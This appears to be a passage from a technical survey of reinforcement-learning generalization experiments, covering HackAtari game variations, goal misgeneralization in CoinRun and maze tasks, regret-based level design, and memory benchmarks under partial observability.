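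Training and test environments can also differ in numerical physical parameters instead of layouts. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues modified six classic environments so that testers can set several internal parameters. Cobbe and colleagues describe the benchmark as training and testing agents on different parameter ranges to measure both interpolation (performance inside the training range) and extrapolation (performance outside it).

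In the earlier example of gravity drawn from between 9 and 11, a test at 10.5 is interpolation and one at 13 is extrapolation. Interpreting a failure requires both tests. A policy that fails at 13 but succeeds at 10.5 has learned to handle only the familiar range, while one that fails at both never learned to handle variation in gravity. The failure at 13 may still have a simpler cause, such as motors too weak for any policy to succeed at that level.

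The hyphi-gym suite includes both grid mazes and MuJoCo mazes, so a tester can try the same kind of change in both to help separate planning problems from movement problems. If the grid agent can handle a moved wall but the MuJoCo agent can't, the problem is more likely to be controlling the body than finding a route. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two agents receive different observations and train separately.

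### Familiar games made easier

When an agent fails on a changed level, the level may be harder than the ones it trained on. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule out this explanation by testing agents on easier versions of the games they trained on. Their tool, HackAtari, changes Atari games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run. It offers more than 224 variations across 33 games.

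In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the paddle's position. The LazyEnemy variation freezes that paddle whenever the ball travels toward the agent. This should barely affect an agent that tracks the ball, but one that relies on the opponent's paddle will miss it.

The agents trained on the original games for 200 million frames, which is over 900 hours of play at 60 frames per second. The team then tested them on 17 games and their variations without further learning. For 15 of the games, they also recruited people online, who practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played one variation for 15. (The paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places.)

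The table shows scores before and after the change for people and two of the algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. The scores leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few lucky games can't distort them.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
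| Pong: LazyEnemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| River Raid: restricted firing | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a road, and stopping the cars should make the crossing trivial. People doubled their score with the cars stopped, but PPO's score fell by three quarters, and three other algorithms fell from about 30 points to zero. In Kangaroo, the player should climb to a captive joey but also earns points by punching monkeys. With the monkeys removed, PPO earned nothing, although people still earned plenty of points. Delfosse and colleagues conclude that the agents had prioritized fighting over the rescue.

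The team measures performance change by dividing a player's advantage over random play in the modified game by its advantage in the original, then subtracting 1. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, people retained 63% of their advantage, so the maze was not easier for them, while PPO retained only 2%.

IMPALA was more robust than the other deep learning agents, but its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games. Delfosse and colleagues infer that an agent's architecture matters more than its learning algorithm. The evidence for this is less clear because the main text says only IMPALA used a different network, while an appendix says PPO used an IMPALA-style network too.

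The comparison with people also has weaknesses. Everyone played the original first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. People could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, while the agents' policies were frozen. In Boxing, people scored below random play in both versions, so their small gain is weak evidence of how easily a competent player would adapt to a new colour. These weaknesses do not explain why an agent that scored 13,525 points in Kangaroo could drop to zero when the dangers were removed.

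### When calm training beats noisy training

A mismatch between training and test conditions does not always hurt performance. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) compared two agents on the same noisy game, one trained with the noise and the other without it, much as a tennis player might practise indoors before an outdoor match. They built 60 game variants (33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout), all small enough for a program to list every state.

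To create the noise, they added a random number δ to each entry of the transition table and rescaled the result so that the probabilities sum to 1:

new probability = (N p + δ) / (N + Σδ)

Here p is the original probability and N is the number of states. The values of δ come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. The noise allows jumps that were impossible before, so a ghost might appear somewhere it could not have walked to. How often this happens depends on how the program handles negative probabilities, which a negative δ can produce and the formula does not address. If the program sets negative values to zero, roughly 4% of moves at low noise and 17% at high noise would lead to a state the ordinary game does not allow.

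The agents stored their estimates in a table with an entry for each state and action. They trained for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 agents of each kind. On one Pac-Man grid, the agent trained without noise scored higher at both noise levels, with both learning algorithms and both methods of exploration. Results were similar on other grids and in Pong and Breakout. The effect also occurred with more natural changes. Agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against the teleporting ones.

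Bono and colleagues plot the advantage as a gap between the two agents' learning curves and also compute the ratio of the areas under those curves, normalised using regret. They report p-values below 0.001, but with 500 agents in each group, even a small difference can produce p-values that low. The advantage did not appear in every setting, and in one Pac-Man setting the agent trained in the noise finished ahead.

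If the agent trained in the noisy game does worse there than the agent trained in the calm game, its training has failed to find the best policy for the noisy game, presumably because noise makes it harder to tell good moves from lucky ones. In principle, training in the noisy game could produce a policy at least as good there as the one learned in the calm game. The curves had levelled off after 1,000 episodes, so a little more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

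To find out when the effect occurs, the researchers measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. This share was larger, on average, in the games where noisy training won, which makes sense if noise leads to situations that never arise in the calm game. However, they also report positive correlations between this share and the calm-trained agent's lead, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong. Taken literally, those correlations conflict with the averages, so the explanation remains unsettled.

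Other experiments favour noisy training. Random actions helped agents in CoinRun, and the simulated running robot's score in Robust Gymnasium fell faster when it had trained without noise. The CoinRun result plausibly differs from Bono and colleagues' because CoinRun agents had to transfer what they learned to new levels, and randomness makes a memorised route less useful. Bono and colleagues tested their agents on their training grid, where memorising is much less of a handicap.

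### Finding the threshold and the cause

Leike and colleagues point out that a test suite can reveal a problem but never establish that there is none, and the same is true of a pair of levels. A single pair also does not show how large a change the agent can tolerate. The lava bridge moves by one cell, the smallest step a grid allows, but most other changes could be made smaller.

In HackAtari's Space Invaders, one variation moves the player's protective shields sideways by 1 pixel and another moves them by 3. The score of DQN, the algorithm that Rainbow extends, fell from 4,173 in the original game to 1,314 with the smaller shift and 475 with the larger one. PPO scored 1,406 in the original game, 1,533 with the smaller shift and 1,158 with the larger one. Testing only the 3-pixel shift would have shown that DQN fails, but not that most of the drop in its score occurs with a shift of 1 pixel.

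A single pair of levels also doesn't identify the feature that caused the failure. In Breakout, PPO's score dropped from 391 to 4 when the paddle and ball turned red. It scored 413 when all the blocks turned red instead, so the drop depends on the colour of the paddle or the ball, not on unfamiliar colours in general. A further test would have to change those two separately. In Freeway, PPO scored 8 when all the cars were stopped, but when they were stopped at the edge it scored 39, more than in the original game. The absence of moving traffic therefore can't be the whole explanation for the low score.

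Changing the agent's input can also narrow down the cause. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that receive the positions of objects instead of raw pixels. One scored 87 in Boxing with either colour, as expected, since its input didn't include colour. In Pong, the same type of agent fell from 19 to −20 against the lazy opponent. Replacing pixels with object positions removed the sensitivity to colour but not the apparent reliance on the opponent's paddle.

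*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same logic to a grid world by shifting one component at a time, such as the starting position, the observations, the reward or the transition rule. In one shift, obstacles that were stationary move one cell at every step. Testing one component at a time separates the broad kinds of change, but a single kind can still include several possible causes.

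### Could any agent have known?

Some of these tests may seem impossible to pass. In the lava world, two rules fit the training data equally well: either lava is deadly wherever it appears, or certain cells are deadly whatever they contain. Only the first rule helps when the bridge moves. The problem resembles goal ambiguity, except that the ambiguity is about how the world works.

An agent can sometimes succeed without resolving the uncertainty, for instance by staying well away from the edge. It can also use knowledge it gained outside the task. Çağatan and Zhao found that capable language models recognised the character L as lava without any training on the task. The 2017 agents started with no such knowledge and could hardly have learned it in a level where the lava never moved.

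HackAtari reduces the problem by choosing changes that people handle easily, but doesn't remove it. If the boxer is white in every training game, nothing in those games shows that his colour is irrelevant. People have seen other games and other clothes, so they assume that the colour doesn't matter.

Someone who plans to use the policy in environments where bridges move needs to know that it will fall into the lava, whether or not it had a fair chance to learn. Blaming the learning algorithm, however, requires evidence that the training data was sufficient to learn the right behavior. CoinRun comes closest to providing this evidence, because agents trained by the same algorithm on enough levels did well on new ones.

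Another way to test the objection is to supply the missing information and see how much of the failure remains. Çağatan and Zhao did this in the boat race, which is a specification problem, by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so ignorance of the goal explained a large part of the failure. But Qwen3-235B-Thinking had scored 48.4 without that instruction, so the remaining shortfall had some other cause.

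## Experiments that vary how clearly training shows the goal

Telling a language model to complete laps gives it the missing goal all at once. When an agent learns only from reward, the tester can reveal the goal gradually by adding distinguishing levels to the training set. In the simplest graded design, the tester varies only the share α of training levels that are distinguishing and trains a new agent at each value. The tester then runs all the agents on the same test levels, nearly all of them distinguishing. As α rises, an agent that pursues the proxy loses more reward in training, and the tester looks for the share at which agents stop pursuing the proxy.

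### CoinRun with a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

The researchers then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels (about 2,000) made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. They did not test any shares between zero and 2%, so the experiment does not show the smallest share that would have worked.

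They also varied the distance between the two goals, in a maze where the cheese appeared at random within a region in the upper right corner. As they enlarged the region, agents became better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But the researchers were surprised that agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though any region larger than one cell removes the ambiguity in the strict sense that Friedl and colleagues define.

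In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that has memory. They placed the coin at a random horizontal position within the last part of the level and widened that part in steps of 10%. Spreading the coins over the last 20% was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere in the level. The maze agents seem to have needed a much wider spread. The games, networks and algorithms all differed, so a threshold measured in one set-up is a poor guide to another.

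Episode length can also control how clearly training shows the goal. In another of Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no points. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes rarely has a reason to stop collecting shields. In 200-step test episodes, this agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. Even the short episodes rewarded apples and never shields, but they rarely included situations in which that difference mattered.

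### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs right will collect some coins because they lie in its path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed at random. The agent took the coin in 59.13% of them. A policy that switched at random between three rightward moves, ignoring the coin, took it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate alone does not show that it sought the coin.

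The gap of 3.63 points over 50,000 levels is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin. A trained agent also avoids monsters and lava, so it survives longer than the random policy and passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation. In one of their examples, the agent jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in plain view behind the agent.

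A better baseline would be an agent that is equally skilled but can't see the coin. To get one, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and reran their original agent. It earned nearly the same reward, so it had probably collected the earlier coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training, so the agents may have had a weak tendency to seek it.

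Armstrong and colleagues were testing ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company where some of them worked. ACE leaves the training levels ambiguous and tries to settle the goal afterwards:

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the end.
2. It explores 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward, and records what it sees in the first 50 steps of each.
3. The algorithm compares these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produces two candidate reward functions. One turned out to favour the right-hand end and the other the coin.
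4. A person looks at one typical image for each candidate and picks the coin.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skips the human choice and maximises the average of the two candidates.

| Policy | Coins taken | Points above baseline | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% | 0 | 0% |
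| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 8% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 | 22% |
| ACE | 71.70% | 16.20 | 36% |

The last column divides the gain by 44.5 points, the difference between the baseline and a perfect score. This calculation assumes that every coin can be reached. By this measure, the standard agent hardly pursued the coin, and ACE did so more often but still far from reliably.

The comparison between ACE and the standard agent is uneven because only ACE trained on levels with moved coins, although it did not receive the true reward in them. Some of ACE's advantage may come from that training rather than from learning the goal better.

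### Three mazes with an adjustable share

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied α much more finely, from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as reference points. They built three grid worlds, all with a mouse in a 13 by 13 maze, a one-in-four chance of a wall in most cells and a limit of 128 steps per episode:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is again to reach a corner, this time the top left. The cheese can lie anywhere in distinguishing levels.
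- In Cheese on a Dish, the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The cheese and the dish share a cell in non-distinguishing levels and usually lie apart in distinguishing ones. Reaching either of them ends the episode, so a mouse that takes the dish first loses the cheese.
- In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns a point for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Non-distinguishing levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is nearly always sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys are useless, and fetching them delays the reward.

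Keys and Chests comes from an earlier game by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown on screen as its inventory.

The sorting of levels is approximate. In Cheese in the Corner, for example, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 7% of the levels that the distinguishing generator produced. No policy can earn any reward in those levels, so the right baseline is the score of an agent trained at α = 1 rather than a perfect score.

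For each value of α, the researchers trained agents by domain randomization, drawing every level from the fixed mixture. Training lasted 200 million steps in the two cheese mazes and 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then measured each agent's average return on 256 distinguishing levels.

In Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, the agents pursued the proxy when α was below about 10%. In Cheese on a Dish, the threshold was about 1%. A run of 200 million steps covers roughly 1.6 million levels, in batches of 256. At α = 1%, a typical batch therefore contained two or three distinguishing levels, and the whole run about 16,000, but the mouse in Cheese in the Corner still learned to head for the corner. At α = 0.001%, the whole run contained about 16 distinguishing levels.

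Theorem 1 allows this failure when α is no larger than the optimisation tolerance ε. Longer training should reduce ε, and so lower the share of distinguishing levels needed to prevent the failure. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish. At α = 0.1%, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, the improvement tailed off, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents were less robust than most agents trained for 200 million steps with the regret-based methods described below.

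The threshold also depends on how the agent sees the maze. Its observation is a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers marked the dish in six grids and the cheese in only one, to produce a clearer failure. When they marked the dish in only one grid, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small α. Adding more copies of the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail. The rewards were identical in all these versions, so the extra copies must have changed which policies training tended to find.

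Langosco and colleagues had earlier found a preference of this kind with pictures. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow colour more than shape.

Most of these games were built to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues say their own examples therefore give little information about how common the failure is in practice. The 1% and 10% thresholds have the same limitation.

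### Choosing levels by regret

Under domain randomization, the agent sees distinguishing levels only as often as they occur in the mixture. Unsupervised environment design replaces the fixed mixture with an adversary, a program that keeps changing the training levels to find those where the agent's regret is highest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such methods.

Prioritised level replay keeps a buffer of 4,096 levels and alternates between searching for levels and training on them. In the version they used, it works like this:

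1. The program draws a batch of new levels from the training mixture and runs the current policy on them without training it.
2. It estimates the policy's regret in each level and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in the buffer.
3. In about one cycle out of three, it instead draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret, and trains the policy on them.
4. It updates the regret estimates for those levels. Once the policy has mastered a level, its regret falls and a harder level can take its place.

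Suppose α is 1% and the mouse always runs to the corner. In a batch of 256 levels, it has little regret in the 253 or so with the cheese in the corner, but high regret in most of the others. Those few high-regret levels enter the buffer and stay there, and later batches add more. The mouse soon trains on distinguishing levels far more than 1% of the time, so always running to the corner makes it miss the cheese more often in training.

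If α is 0.00001, however, a distinguishing level appears only once in about 390 batches. Prioritised level replay can repeat that level but can't produce others like it.

ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a step to deal with this. After each round of training, it copies the levels it has just used, applies 12 small random edits to each copy, and estimates the policy's regret on the edited levels. Those with high regret enter the buffer. In the main experiments, the edits to a corner maze could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting cell, but not move the cheese. ACCEL therefore could not create the first level with cheese outside the corner, but once it had one, it could fill the buffer with variations on it.

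The researchers ran both methods with two estimates of regret. One used the exact best possible return, which their program found in Keys and Chests by comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The other used the common substitute, the agent's highest return so far in the level.

In Cheese in the Corner, domain randomization failed at α = 1%, but every combination of method and estimate succeeded, and some also succeeded at lower values of α. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three worlds at every positive α, down to 0.00001. The more flexible method and the better estimate generally gave better results, except for ACCEL with the substitute estimate in Keys and Chests.

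Theorem 2 guarantees robustness at every value of α, but at α = 0 neither practical method could find distinguishing levels, because no available edit could create them. The researchers then gave ACCEL an edit that moved the cheese to a random cell, and similar edits in the other worlds. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and avoided the failure even at α = 0, with either estimate of regret. But the final edit to each copy made this change, so the designers had already supplied the kind of variation that mattered. The result is therefore weaker evidence about cases where nobody knows which feature to vary.

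Another version tested how much ACCEL gains from copying levels. Its final edit placed the cheese in the corner with probability 1 − α, so copies of a distinguishing level usually lost the feature that made it useful. This version did worse than the one that left the cheese where it was, which suggests that multiplying rare levels is important to ACCEL's success.

A run in the cheese mazes took about 80 minutes with these methods and 40 with domain randomization, because the adversary's search runs the policy on many levels without training it on them. The comparison gave every method the same number of training steps but not the same amount of computing. The experiment with 1.5 billion steps suggests that the extra computing alone does not explain the advantage, at least in Cheese on a Dish.

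### When the estimate of regret is biased

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL failed when it estimated regret from the highest return achieved so far, and did worse than domain randomization. It succeeded in the same world with exact regret, so the estimate must be largely responsible for the failure.

The substitute misses regret in any level where the agent has never done well. In the cheese mazes, the mouse may find the cheese by chance while exploring, which reveals the reward it usually fails to get. A high return by chance is less likely in a distinguishing level of Keys and Chests, because there are only three chests among ten keys and the mouse has to reach the chests quickly.

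The following figures are made up to illustrate the effect:

| Level | Best possible return | Best so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The mouse has far more to learn in the level with 10 keys, but the program estimates no regret there and discards the level. It keeps the level with 3 keys, where performance merely varies. ACCEL then makes edited copies of that level, and the copies compete for space in the buffer. Prioritised level replay makes no copies, so the same bias does less harm. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation.

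This is a serious limitation in larger environments, where exact regret is rarely available. The researchers suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible return, or using the agent's own predictions of future reward. Neither is sure to work, because a second policy may also miss the chests.

### A map of where the mouse succeeds

An average over 256 levels doesn't show where the failures occur. A mouse that gets the cheese half the time may succeed equally often wherever the cheese is, or it may always succeed when the cheese is in one half of the maze and never when it is in the other.

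The researchers made 122 versions of one corner maze, with the same walls and starting cell but the cheese in a different place each time. They ran each policy on all 122 and coloured each cell by the average return when the cheese was there. The area in which the mouse succeeded generally grew as α rose or as the training method became more advanced.

Some maps also had blind spots, places where a generally successful policy failed to collect the cheese. A blind spot covering three cells would lower the average by only about 2%, but someone who always keeps cheese in one of those cells would see the mouse fail every time. The maps used a single wall layout and one of the eight training runs for each condition, so they show that blind spots occur but not how common they are.

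### Lost competence or the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored the same behaviour twice, once with the true reward and once with a proxy reward that was not used in training, to distinguish goal misgeneralization from lost competence. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse earns one point of proxy reward the first time it reaches the corner.

| True score | Proxy score | Likely explanation |
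|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The mouse pursues the cheese |
| Low | High | The mouse competently pursues the corner |
| Low | Low | The mouse has lost its competence or pursues some third goal |
| High | High | The mouse satisfies both goals, perhaps because the corner is on its way |

The two scores distinguish the goals most clearly in Cheese on a Dish, where the mouse usually can't collect both objects before the episode ends. In Keys and Chests, no simple proxy reward was available, so the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse carried. There are only three chests to open, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the mouse values keys too highly.

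Nearly all the agents did well on non-distinguishing levels. The one exception was the Keys and Chests agent trained at α = 1, which did poorly with few keys and many chests, a combination it had never seen in training. On distinguishing levels, the true score dropped and the proxy score rose as α fell. The mice could still find their way around unfamiliar mazes but went to the wrong place.

An agent can suffer both kinds of failure, depending on what changes. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order in a 3D world by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot skilfully and kept losing points, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than a policy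 that moved at random, and worse than it would have done without the skill to follow the bot.

Langosco and colleagues tried to draw the distinction mathematically. Their method compares two explanations of a recorded path τ. In the first, an agent is heading for some goal R, and in the second, a simple device d reacts to whatever is in front of it by a fixed rule:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals

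p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules

The weights η set how likely each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. If reward is low and the agent explanation makes the path more probable, the researchers call the failure goal misgeneralization. They tested this on paths they scripted in a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible cell as a possible goal. The probability that a path came from an agent was 0.9999 when it led to the goal's former location and 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow, and choosing sensible weights for all possible goals is difficult.

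Paths that led to the correct goal also scored 0.9999. The method detects purposeful behaviour, which a policy shows just as clearly whether its goal is right or wrong.

For the same reason, consistent behaviour is not evidence of success. Suppose the tester runs a corner-seeking mouse twice from the same cell, once with the cheese in the corner and once with it elsewhere. The mouse takes the same route both times, so its action agreement is 100%. A mouse that pursues the cheese changes course and scores lower. High agreement is reassuring when the change between runs should not affect the right action, as with slight sensor noise, but here agreement is high because the mouse ignores the cheese.

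Even a high proxy score identifies the agent's goal only among the goals that the tester compared. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that wants to move right behaves the same as one that wants to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues distinguished these goals by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes and went through it every time. However, the part of its network that predicts future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Neither this part nor the part that chooses actions had learned to value the coin, and each had learned a different substitute for it.

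## Experiments that vary how much of the state the agent can see

The mice in the graded maze experiments saw the whole grid, so a mouse that ran to the corner had ignored cheese it could see. Testers study state ambiguity on its own by hiding part of the state while keeping the goal and rules fixed.

### Two places that look the same

*Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives the classic account of perceptual aliasing, a kind of state ambiguity in which different states look the same to the agent. In its example, an agent has to get from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two places that both look like a hall, but it has to go east from one and west from the other.

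A policy that assigns one action to each observation makes the agent go the same way in both halls. In one of them the agent never gets out, so the average number of steps to the printer is infinite. Choosing at random helps, because the agent eventually goes the right way. Kaelbling and colleagues calculate that the best policy without memory sends the agent east 59% of the time and west 41%. To do better, the agent has to use what it has already seen and done.

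In the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) that describes such a task, O(o | s) is the probability that the agent receives observation o in state s. Barfuss and Mann (2021) point out in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* that this function covers both noisy sensors and hidden states. A noisy sensor has a reading for every state but sometimes gives the wrong one. With hidden states, there are fewer observations than states, so some states share an observation.

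The agent's belief state b(s) is the probability that it is in state s, given everything it has observed and done so far. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it can update this belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summed over previous states s

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor in front gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. A policy that maps beliefs to actions can be optimal, but finding an optimal one exactly is practical only for small problems, and the update requires a model of the environment. Most of the agents below instead use a neural network that condenses the history into a fixed-length list of numbers, which is not guaranteed to keep all the information the belief would contain.

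### A junction with an adjustable cue

Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows a mouse whether the cheese is to the left or right of a junction at the far end, with equal probability. A copy of the sign hangs at the junction, but a curtain hides it with probability q.

A mouse without memory goes the right way whenever it sees the second sign and half the time when it doesn't, so if it misses the sign with probability q, its success rate is (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2. A mouse that remembers the first sign always succeeds.

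| q | Without memory | With memory | Value of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

If a trained mouse scores 0.9 at q = 0.4, it has recovered half of what memory is worth there.

A network that can store the sign won't necessarily learn to do so. If the curtain is always open in training, the first sign is redundant, and a mouse that ignores it loses no reward until the test. If q is 0.02 in training, ignoring the sign lowers the mouse's average reward by only 0.01, which is within the training tolerance of 0.02 used earlier to illustrate goal misgeneralization. When the relevant evidence is rare, an agent can therefore fail to learn to use memory for the same reason that it can fail to learn the goal.

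### A worse agent or a harder task

If the first sign is removed, 0.8 is the best score any mouse can get at q = 0.4, because the missing information never reaches it. A mouse that gets the same score with the first sign in place has forgotten something it saw. The score drops from 1.0 to 0.8 in both cases, so the drop alone doesn't reveal the cause.

The tester needs a reference score to tell the two cases apart, and must decide how much the reference agent knows. A mouse that always knows the cheese's location scores 1.0 with or without the first sign, so its score cannot distinguish the two cases. A better reference is an agent with a complete record of everything the tested agent could have observed, which scores 1.0 with the first sign and 0.8 without it.

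*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. In the version with the least information, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. With "perfect memory", it sees a chart of all its hits and misses. With full observability, it also sees the ships.

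In their 10 by 10 version, the ships cover 14 cells. The agent loses 1 point per shot and earns 100 for sinking every ship. An agent that could see the ships would need 14 shots and score 86, while one that fired at random without repeating a cell would need about 94 shots and score about 6. Even an agent with perfect memory could not reliably score 86, so the gap between an agent's score and 86 is a poor measure of how well it remembers.

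Even a perfect agent's score can fall when the tester changes the setting. In the T-Maze, which resembles the junction with q = 1, the best possible return is 4γⁿ⁺¹, where n is the length of the corridor and γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the best return falls from 3.58 for a corridor of 10 cells to 1.45 for one of 100. A tester who plotted only the raw return might mistake this drop for a failure of memory.

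### What memory can recover

Testers have several ways to hide the state, and each one calls for a different use of memory.

| Change | Example | Task for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller field of view | The agent sees only a few cells ahead | Build a map and track its own position |
| Masked features | A walking robot loses its position readings | Add up velocities over time |
| Occlusion | Obstacles flicker in and out of view | Keep track of objects that disappear |
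| Sensor noise | A reading varies around the true value | Combine many readings |
| Hidden opponent intent | The agent doesn't know the other player's strategy | Infer it from past moves |

The severity of these changes can be compared only by their effect on the best achievable return, because removing three cells from a view and adding noise of 0.1 to a sensor have no other common unit. Even changes of the same kind can differ in how much history the agent needs. If the tester hides a robot's velocities, the agent can estimate them from the last few positions, but estimating hidden positions requires adding up velocities over a much longer history.

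An agent can often estimate the true value behind noisy readings by averaging them. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error of the mean of n readings is that of a single reading divided by √n, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02 over 25 readings. This works only if the quantity stays constant while the agent takes the readings or the agent can allow for how it changes. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as the upward shift from the CartPole wrapper, but a policy trained with this shift could learn to correct for it.

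In RockSample, an older test that Tao and colleagues include in their suite, an agent can gather the information it is missing. A rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. Checking a rock from a distance d gives the right answer with probability ½(1 + 2^(−d/D)), where D is the largest distance on the map, so a check is 75% accurate from distance D and 100% accurate at the rock itself. If good and bad rocks are equally common, one "good" reading from distance D raises the belief that the rock is good to 0.75, and a second raises it to 0.5625/(0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9. The rover can also drive closer to get a more accurate reading. A mouse at the junction with no first sign and a closed curtain cannot gather more information in either way.

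### POPGym and the maze that needed no memory

Before 2023, most tests of memory used navigation. In *POPGym*, Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues (2023) assembled 15 partially observable tasks, each with at least three difficulty settings. The tasks include card games, Battleship, noisy pole balancing and two mazes. They trained 13 kinds of network with the PPO algorithm, three times on each task at each difficulty, for a total of 1,755 runs.

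The team scored each run by its best average reward during training, on a scale from −1 to 1, then averaged the scores over all tasks. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that updates a stored summary at each step, scored highest at 0.349. An ordinary network without memory scored 0.067, and several newer memory designs scored only slightly higher or even lower.

In the mazes, however, the memoryless network scored highest on almost all tasks, although it could see only adjacent cells. Morad and colleagues attribute this to wall following. An agent that keeps a wall on one side can explore all of a maze that has no loops, and if there are loops, a little randomness helps it escape them. Narrowing the view in such a maze hides a lot of the state but may not make memory useful. Without the mazes, the memoryless network's average fell to −0.010, and the GRU's was 0.326.

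One network had no memory of its observations but was given the number of steps that had passed. It nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task with the positions hidden, even though the step count isn't enough to work out the positions. An agent can therefore outperform a memoryless one without remembering its observations, and Morad and colleagues recommend this network as a standard baseline.

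In Battleship, memory did not noticeably help. The team suspected that PPO was the cause, since all 13 networks reached almost the same reward. But without a run in which the agent could see its past shots, they could not tell whether the networks had failed to remember those shots or had failed to learn the game at all.

### POBAX and the room for improvement

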